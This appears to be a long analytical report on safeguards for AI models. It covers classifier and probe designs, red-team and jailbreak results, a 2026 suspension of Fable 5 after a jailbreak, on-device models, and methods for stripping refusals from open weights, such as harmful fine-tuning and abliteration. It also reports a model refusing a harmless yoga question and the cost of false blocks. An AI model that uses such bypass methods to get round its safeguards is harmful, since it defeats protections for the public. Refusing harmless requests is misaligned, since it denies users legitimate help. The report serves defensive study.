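In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the older design and found that checking requests and replies separately was a weakness. The output classifier never saw the question, and some harmful replies look innocent without it. Some requests were only recognisable as harmful once the model had started to respond. Two attacks that exploited this weakness also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The gap between them suggested that attackers might find versions that reduce the model's performance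 less.

The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It was more robust but needed about 50% more computing power. They then put a small classifier in front of a larger one, much as OpenAI does for Astra. The small one's mistakes waste some computing time but don't block anybody.

The last change was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe takes the activations the main model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned number and adds up the results. In outline, p = σ(W·ψ + b), where ψ is the activations, W and b are learned, and σ turns the sum into a probability. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for even a small separate classifier.

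Training a probe to work on unfinished replies is hard because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful reply and a harmless one open with the same innocuous paragraph, standard training would lead the probe to score that paragraph at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the positions the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome.

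Human testers attacked each version with eight questions about weapons. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
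| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. If the older design added about as much as the 2025 system did, the new one adds less than 1%. The new design's refusal rate was 0.05%, against 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the older design. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the fall in refusals look larger.

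The security results are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably stronger than the older design, but there's little basis for ranking it above the two versions in between. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the version that put a small classifier in front of a large one.

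### How long an expert needs

Since determined experts usually get through, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how long it takes them. Its staff pose as attackers, with the companies' cooperation, and look for a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested, but the effort required had changed. For biological misuse, a publicly known technique broke one leading model after ten minutes of expert time. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new technique.

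The improvement was narrow. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Providers build their strongest classifiers for particular subjects, so a model may have little protection beyond refusal training on others. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

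In spring 2026 AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The earlier seven-hour figure was for a different subject, so the shorter time doesn't show that defences had weakened. Most subjects outside biology had taken ten minutes to jailbreak, so six hours on cybersecurity suggests that strong protection had spread to at least one more field.

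Expert hours are a rough measure because they come from a few very skilled people, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Automation could also make them less informative. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How many people a classifier blocks

A guard model with a false-positive rate well below 1% can still wrongly block many requests on a large service. If the service receives N legitimate requests a day and the model wrongly blocks a share f of them, it blocks N × f legitimate requests a day. At 100 million legitimate requests a day, the rates above give the following totals.

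| False-positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked per day |
|---|---|
| 0.05% (Anthropic's 2026 system) | 50,000 |
| 0.38% (Anthropic's usable 2025 system) | 380,000 |
| 1.74% (the same, with a broader list) | 1,740,000 |
| 13.1% (the strictest platform in Unit 42's test) | 13,100,000 |
| 44% (Anthropic's 2025 prototype) | 44,000,000 |

Anthropic's figures of 0.05% and 44% are shares of all traffic refused, so they include some correct refusals, but dangerous requests are too rare for this to change the figures much. That rarity also means that most blocks can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100 million requests a day are dangerous and the guard model catches 95% of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would block 950 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be wrong.

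Classifiers also block harmless requests more often in some subjects than in others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for general traffic. A chemistry teacher or a security engineer can be blocked every week by a classifier that most users never notice.

### Repeated attempts and bans

Because most flags are mistakes, a provider can't reasonably ban an account after a single flag. A pattern over time is better evidence. If 0.05% of harmless requests are falsely flagged, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day for a month has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.4% chance of three or more. The calculation assumes false flags occur independently, so it understates the risk for the chemistry teacher. Human review before a ban helps with such cases.

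An attacker who keeps failing produces flags much faster than an ordinary user, but needs many attempts to succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance p = 1% of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. A provider that closes the account after ten attempts instead of a hundred therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about six without improving the classifier.

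A ban can follow any failed attempt, rather than a fixed number of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure leads to a ban with probability b, the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is p / (p + (1 − p)b). When p is 1%, that chance is about 9% if one in ten failures leads to a ban, and about 2% if one in two does.

The attacker can open more accounts, and with a 9% chance of success on each, ten accounts bring the overall chance back to about 62%. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get, such as when they require a payment method or proof of identity. Attackers also learn from failure, which the formula leaves out. Someone may work out a jailbreak on other systems and then succeed on the first attempt.

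Better classifiers make bans more effective because they force attackers to try more often. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and they could continue after the classifier blocked them. An ordinary customer with anything like that record would stand out. Monitoring requires the provider to keep what customers write. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the change carried "real costs" with customers.

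### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards assuming that some jailbreaks would succeed. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to the model in response to a jailbreak.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were one model in two forms, as were the later 5.1 and 5.2 releases. Mythos 5 was the less restricted form, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

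Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about jailbreaks, and that the department then cited national security and the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands.

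Those concerns arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describing the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It argued that every provider's safeguards are open to narrow jailbreaks, so applying this standard to all of them "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Testers from the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but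 wanted a transparent process set out in law.

In its later tests on the same material, older and cheaper models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

This argument is strong on the harm done by that particular jailbreak but weaker on the safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, so an official might reasonably worry less about what had got past them than about what else could. Anthropic answered that the behaviour lay inside its safety margin, meaning that the jailbreak had entered the margin without getting near what the margin protects. The public evidence for that comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which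 had an obvious interest in the outcome. Anthropic did report that the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The administration lifted the restrictions in stages. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that in late June it was still debating how to release the models. On 26 June it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government "to address risks", according to Fortune (2026). A second letter from Lutnick on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick said publicly that the government and Anthropic had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported.

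Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. It therefore added to the burden on programmers and security workers, even though the technique it blocks was harmless, according to the company.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, regardless of the other three criteria. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A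 jailbreak would have rated as serious if it led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could, but it would rate zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By that test, the Amazon finding would presumably also score zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A government that cares about how the safeguards might fail next would want a scale that also counts what a jailbreak reveals about them. The draft partly does this by letting reviewers raise a score when a jailbreak has no quick fix or is dangerous in combination with others.

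## Capable models move to laptops and phones, and what developers lose, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because the public could use it only through hosted services. Nobody can switch off a model for everyone once its weights are on other people's computers. This mattered less in 2023 than it does now, because the models people could run at home were poor.

### From Llama to the phone

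In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of Llama, a family of models ranging in size from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (another word for weights), to researchers who applied for them. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later someone posted the weights as a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers. Hobbyists soon had the smallest version running on laptops. That July Meta released Llama 2 to the public, with some restrictions on its use.

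Small models improved quickly after that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has collected scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing would score 25%. A 7-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral released in autumn 2023 scored 18%, while GPT-4 scored 31%. By July 2025, an LG model that fit on one gaming graphics card scored 74%. GPT-5, released the next month, scored 85%.

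Laptops show the same trend. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model available at each point that would run at a usable speed on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best model's score on a combined benchmark index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The laptop had 128 GB of memory throughout, so most of the gain came from the models. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for ordinary computers. *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it can write code, use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

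Phones have much less memory to spare. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the limit for flagship phones in 2026 at roughly 4 billion parameters. By the end of the year, some developers had far exceeded that limit using quantization, distillation and sparse models.

### Quantization and the memory sum

A byte is eight bits, so the memory a model's weights need is

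memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Bonsai 27B is an extreme example of compression. The company PrismML made it from Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. At 16 bits per weight, 27 billion parameters need 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB. At 4 bits, the same calculation gives 13.5 GB, although PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) lists a good 4-bit version at 18 GB, presumably because such versions keep some weights at higher precision. At Bonsai's 1.125 bits, the calculation gives 3.8 GB, close to the 3.9 GB that PrismML reports.

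The figure of 1.125 bits per weight comes from how PrismML stores the weights. Each weight takes one bit, which stands for either −1 or +1, and each group of weights shares a 16-bit scale that sets their magnitude. One scale for every 128 weights would add 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per weight. A second version of Bonsai, meant for laptops, also allows a weight of zero and takes up 5.9 GB. A choice among three values takes about 1.585 bits, and adding the same scale makes 1.71, the figure PrismML gives.

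Besides its weights, a model needs memory for a cache, which holds intermediate results for the conversation so far and grows with its length. Epoch AI calculated the total for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with about 22.4 GiB of usable memory (a GiB is 7% more than a GB). A 27-billion-parameter model at roughly 4 bits just fits, with 13.6 GiB for the weights, 6.6 GiB for the cache of a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for the supporting software. On the same assumptions, the newer RTX 5090 can hold about 40 billion parameters. But models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, which increases the cache to about 15 GiB and would lower the 5090's limit to around 25 billion parameters.

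On a phone, a model can use only the memory that the operating system and other apps leave free. PrismML says a model can use about 6 GB on an iPhone with 12 GB, which leaves Bonsai roughly 2 GB for everything besides its weights.

Rounding every weight to one of two values makes a model somewhat less capable. On PrismML's own tests, the original model averaged 85.0 over 15 benchmarks, the laptop version 80.5 and the phone version 76.1. The tool use score fell from 80 to 74 on the laptop version, which roughly fits the company's description of staying within a few points of the original, but the phone version scored 66. The mathematics score fell much less, from 95.3 to 91.7. Quantization can also weaken a model's refusals, which is a problem for anyone relying on refusal training on a device.

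### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher answers many questions, often writing out its reasoning, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the answers. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token. These probabilities are more informative than a single answer because they also show which other tokens were likely.

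Distillation improves a model of a given size without changing how much memory it needs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own Qwen model of the same size four months earlier. Apple's current models also depend on distillation. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes an Apple vice president describing them as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini".

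A student model can learn from a hosted model's answers without access to its weights, as Vicuna did from ChatGPT's. Some of a hosted model's abilities may therefore appear in a model that anyone can download, even if the company that built the hosted model never releases any weights.

### Models that use some of their parameters at a time

An ordinary model reads all of its weights from memory to write each token, so its speed depends on how fast the memory can deliver them. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits reads about 40 GB per token. A 2024 MacBook Pro's memory delivers 546 GB a second, which allows at most 14 tokens a second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12 in practice.

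A sparse model, usually called a mixture of experts, reads far fewer parameters per token. Its developer divides most of the network into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion for each token, and it generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop.

All the experts still have to be stored, because the next token may need different ones. Tom's Hardware's *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* describes an extreme attempt to run a model without holding every expert in memory. An Italian engineer kept GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a computer's drive and loaded experts into 25 GB of memory as they were needed. It ran at 0.05 to 0.1 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take 50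 to 100 minutes.

Apple's most powerful on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, also keeps its experts in storage but swaps them into memory less often. It has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple explains that flash storage is too slow to swap experts for every token, so a small part of the model selects a set of experts based on the prompt and repeats the selection periodically as the model generates its answer. Many other experts are always in use and stay in memory, which further reduces the data to move.

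Apple's published scores for this model are for speech. Its graders rated the new voices 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for the old system, and preferred the new dictation 44.7% of the time and the previous version 17.6%. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) tested the model more broadly, from outside, on a MacBook Pro. The model and its safety models held 2.0 GiB of memory just after a long request, while an open model of the same class, run in the usual way, held about 15 GiB. Apple's model came last of four on 20 mathematics problems. Apple's guide for developers advises against using it for basic maths, code or logical reasoning, so at least for now it is a poor tool for writing malware.

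The table shows how the techniques combine. The last column is the size in bits divided by the number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Size of weights | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 63 GB | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, 4-bit version | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed for laptops | 284 billion | 13 billion | 80.8 GB | 2.3 |
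| Bonsai 27B, phone version | 27 billion | 27 billion | 3.9 GB | 1.2 |
| Apple AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | 1 to 4 billion | 4.95 GB | 2.0 |

Loading experts from storage also works for models that anyone can download. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes a system that runs a public model this way on an iPhone. In November 2026, Edge0 (2026) released the weights of Edge0-145B, which has 145 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion at a time. Each group of 64 experts shares large blocks of weights, so each expert stores only its differences. Edge0 reports more than 80 tokens a second on a laptop and results competitive with some leading hosted models.

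Edge0 gives a peak memory use of 29 GB, which is hard to reconcile with the library of experts, about 40 GB in size, that it describes in the computer's main memory. Perhaps the peak leaves out part of the library. If the 29 GB figure is right, the model fits on many more laptops than DeepSeek V4 Flash does. If it needs closer to 70 GB, the advance is smaller, because owners of expensive laptops were already running models with more parameters in the spring.

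### How far behind the best hosted models

In August 2025 Epoch AI's Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match the best models. They calculated the largest model each card could hold, using the memory sum above, and picked the best open models below that size. They fitted one trend line to those models' scores and another to the best scores of any model, then measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on a combined index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The index includes both tests, so these aren't four independent results.

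A later Epoch AI estimate, covering open-weight models of any size, found that they lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This rule is generous to open models, because it counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months.

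Most of the models behind the four-month figure are far too big for a gaming card, so it doesn't show that the lag for home users has shrunk since 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work that runs to late October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. The 2025 estimate counted only models that fit entirely in a card's memory at 4 bits. Bonsai and Edge0-145B get past that limit in different ways, so the same method would now miss some of the best options for a home computer. The leading hosted models have also improved quickly, so the lag could have moved in either direction.

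Both estimates probably understate how far behind open models are in ordinary use. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Small models are especially likely to be tuned this way. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that explanation, though voters may also prefer the style of larger models. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves those out. And an open model's score often comes from the full-precision version, while the copy on a laptop is compressed and does slightly worse.

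The strongest open models are still too large for nearly all home computers. GLM-5.2 needs about 1.5 TB at 16 bits and 372 GB at 4 bits, and the 4-bit version would fill twelve RTX 5090s before counting the cache. Compressed as heavily as Bonsai, it would still need about 105 GB. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model of similar ability in roughly 18 months, but that model would have to be much smaller than GLM-5.2.

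People with ordinary computers can use GLM-5.2 sooner by renting data-centre hardware or paying a company that already runs it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a test run of 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI and Epoch AI both find that open models lag the frontier by several months.

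### Seeing misuse

When someone asks a model on a laptop for ransomware, the developer doesn't find out. AISI lists detecting misuse among the abilities that developers permanently lose when they release weights. This loss is hard to separate from privacy, one of the main attractions of local models. PrismML advertises that the user's data never leaves the machine, which a lawyer with confidential files has good reason to want.

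Developers still get some information about a model after people download it. Download sites count downloads, and people who alter a model often publish the result, so a developer can find out that a version without refusals exists. Firms that host the model may report abuse, and investigators sometimes recover a criminal's files. These sources show what people could be doing with a model or, usually long afterwards, what a few of them did, but they would not identify a user during an extortion attempt.

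Testing before release is a better substitute, because the developer can measure what the model could help someone do and still decide not to release it. AISI considers audits with full access to a model one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. A developer could also run the model as a hosted service first and watch how people misuse it. Neither approach helps with uses that appear later, after someone fine-tunes the model for a new purpose or connects it to better tools.

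### Cutting off a user

Developers of open-weight models usually rely on licences instead of bans. These licences often carry conditions, which commonly restrict use by number of users, age or location, according to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. Other licences have hardly any conditions. Epoch AI classifies Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted, but Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of the strongest open models of spring 2026, as unrestricted. Bonsai's Apache 2.0 licence has no rule against harmful use.

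Licences work best on people who would have behaved reasonably without them. Simon wanted to know how Apple's model worked, but Apple's licence prohibits reverse engineering, so he left the model file unopened and studied it from outside. A large company will usually comply too, because it is easy to find and has money to lose in court. A ransomware gang already risks prison, so the threat of a claim for breach of licence adds little. The developer would also have to discover the breach and identify who was responsible before it could sue. Even if it won, any copy the gang kept would still work.

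Developers can instead try to choose who gets the weights, as Meta did with the first Llama, but this only works while every recipient keeps the files private. After a single leak, the developer cannot revoke access from anyone who obtains a copy, whereas the provider of a hosted model can close an account if a customer shares the password.

Firms that rent out hardware or host open models can still ban customers. This could matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. Bans depend on each firm looking for misuse, though, and a banned customer can move to a firm that doesn't.

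### Fixing a weakness for everyone

After Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to all users. The developer of an open-weight model can fix a similar weakness in the next version, but can't make anybody install it. The users most likely to keep the old version are those who want the weakness. Even if 95% of users update, the remaining 5% may include nearly everyone who was exploiting it.

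When a developer fixes a model, people who have released their own versions of it also have to update them. Bonsai is PrismML's compressed copy of Qwen3.6 27B. If Alibaba improved Qwen's refusals, Bonsai users would get the improvement only after PrismML compressed the new model and they downloaded it. Thousands of smaller projects may no longer have anyone to make such updates.

Updates work better against indirect prompt injection, where the owner wants the fix and will probably install it quickly, even for an open model.

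Developers keep more of this power over closed models on devices. Apple can deliver a new model with the operating system, and Simon found that its safety models run separately from the main model, so Apple can update them on their own. He also notes that users can't pin the model to a version. An owner can still delay system updates, and a device that stays offline doesn't receive them. Somebody who has extracted the weights can keep using them after Apple updates the model.

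AISI also counts the permanence of open weights as a benefit. A hospital or researcher may want a model that no provider can change or retire without warning, but that is hard to offer if the developer can repair every copy.

### Withdrawing the model

If the June 2026 directive had concerned an open-weight model, the government could have ordered the developer to stop offering it and pressed download sites to delete it, but copies already on people's computers would have kept working. Casper et al., in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe the spread of such models as irreversible. The first Llama, for example, spread by torrent, which has no central copy to delete and survives as long as someone continues to share the files.

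Removing a model from download sites does have some effect, because many people look only on one or two well-known sites, and some would give up if the model were gone. Removal works better on large models than on small ones, and compressing a model to run on a phone makes it much harder to suppress. At 100 megabits a second, the full weights of GLM-5.2 take about 33 hours to download, while Bonsai's phone version takes about five minutes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

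Speed matters more than thoroughness when a site takes down a model. A site that removes it within an hour may prevent most of the copying, but people often discover dangers weeks or months after a release, once they have had time to experiment. By then there may be many altered versions under other names, and the site has to find and judge each one separately.

Withdrawing a closed model from phones and laptops is easier, because its developer can send an update that deletes or disables it. Like any update, this may not reach every device, and the model was usually less capable to begin with.

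Competition limits what developers can achieve by withdrawing a model, even a hosted one. A determined user will switch if another developer offers an equally capable model for download. Otherwise, withdrawing a hosted model restricts access to its capabilities until an open model catches up. Epoch AI's estimates suggest this takes four to six months on average, and probably somewhat longer in practice. AISI regards this interval as time for defenders to use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards.

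## Removing refusals from downloaded weights, 2023 to 2026

Refusal training is the one guardrail that comes with a downloaded model, because it is built into the weights. It is also easy to undo. The training changes how a model responds to harmful requests but leaves most of the model's knowledge intact, so removing the refusals usually leaves a model that complies with those requests and is nearly as capable as the original.

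### Why refusals are shallow

Refusal training uses far fewer examples than the general training that comes before it. Teaching the model to open with an apology is a small change, but it is enough to stop harmful answers, because the most likely continuation after "I cannot" is the rest of a refusal.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found signs of this shortcut in Llama and Gemma models. It compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training gave to each token of a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Safety training had made the models less likely to start a harmful answer but had done little to stop them from continuing one.

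Refusals also seem to depend on small parts of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, the safety behaviour of Llama models depended on just 50 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In another, 5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 90% of the effect.

The small number of refusal examples may matter too. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a theoretical result that further training weakens a behaviour more when the model learned it from less data. A fine-tuned model therefore tends to drift back towards its original training, in which it had not learned to refuse.

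This evidence comes from selected models and doesn't prove that safety training only affects a model's style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also cautions that finding a few components behind refusals doesn't show that all of a model's safety is a filter added at the end.

### A few examples are enough

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how much fine-tuning it takes to weaken refusals. They used a small Llama 2 model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They then sent each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5, the most harmful rating.

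| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a harmless general set | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and removed most of its refusals. None of the examples appeared in the test, and so few could hardly have taught the model much about 11 kinds of harm. The model presumably knew most of what it needed already, and the fine-tuning made it willing to answer.

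The results for harmless data matter to many more people. A school that fine-tunes a model into a tutor, for example, could weaken its refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its training to refuse. Refusals about malware and fraud were among those that weakened most.

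A provider that offers fine-tuning can add safety examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5's replies that were harmful fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. The provider can also screen the data, although OpenAI's screening at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Someone fine-tuning downloaded weights can skip both measures.

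### A single direction

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers often treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space can correspond to a concept, such as humour or the language of the text, and moving the point along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept in what the model writes.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction on which refusal depended. Suppressing it made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

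Abliteration permanently changes a model's weights, which has the same effect as suppressing the refusal direction. Changing a 70-billion-parameter model this way cost less than $5 in computing.

Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusal from a model changed little on most tests of general ability, which suggests that refusal is not closely tied to the model's understanding of subjects such as chemistry or crime. Most of the decision to refuse seems to depend on one dimension out of thousands, which an attacker can change without affecting much else.

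The same direction may help explain some jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues found that a meaningless string, of the type Zou and colleagues' search program produces, suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. They tested one string on one model, so the result is only suggestive.

Refusal probably involves more than a single direction, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including some for safety and some where the model lacked an ability, and found that they had different directions. Some components of refusal remained after the researchers suppressed a direction. Arditi and colleagues were also unsure whether their direction represents refusal itself or something like "danger". Refusal can still be shallow if it depends on several directions, but removing all of it may take more work.

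### The safety gap

FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, has measured how much dangerous ability refusal training holds back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, first estimate a model's effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

For biology, the compliance rate is the share of 283 questions about biological weapons that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy is the model's score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. Models rarely refuse the test questions because most are harmless. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the model without its safeguards and the model as released.

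A model that refuses every question on the test scores zero, however much it knows, whereas guessing among the four options each time would score about 0.25.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Most of the released versions complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous questions, although the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed accuracy at any size. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

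The gap grows with size because larger models know more. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% at every size. The gap is then 0.9 times the accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The released versions mostly score below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer that tests only those versions won't see the danger increase.

The measure is rough because multiplying the two scores would overstate the danger if a model does worse on real weapons questions than on harmless ones about the same science. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but they tested only these two model families.

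### Tampering with 21 models

The largest comparison so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI. The team tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Seven of the attacks involved fine-tuning on harmful examples or manipulating the model's internal activity, and two used only harmless data, to imitate accidental damage. The team tried 40 variations of each attack on each model, because a safeguard that resists one version of an attack may fail against another.

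An automated judge scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The team counted only versions that lost no more than 10% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%.

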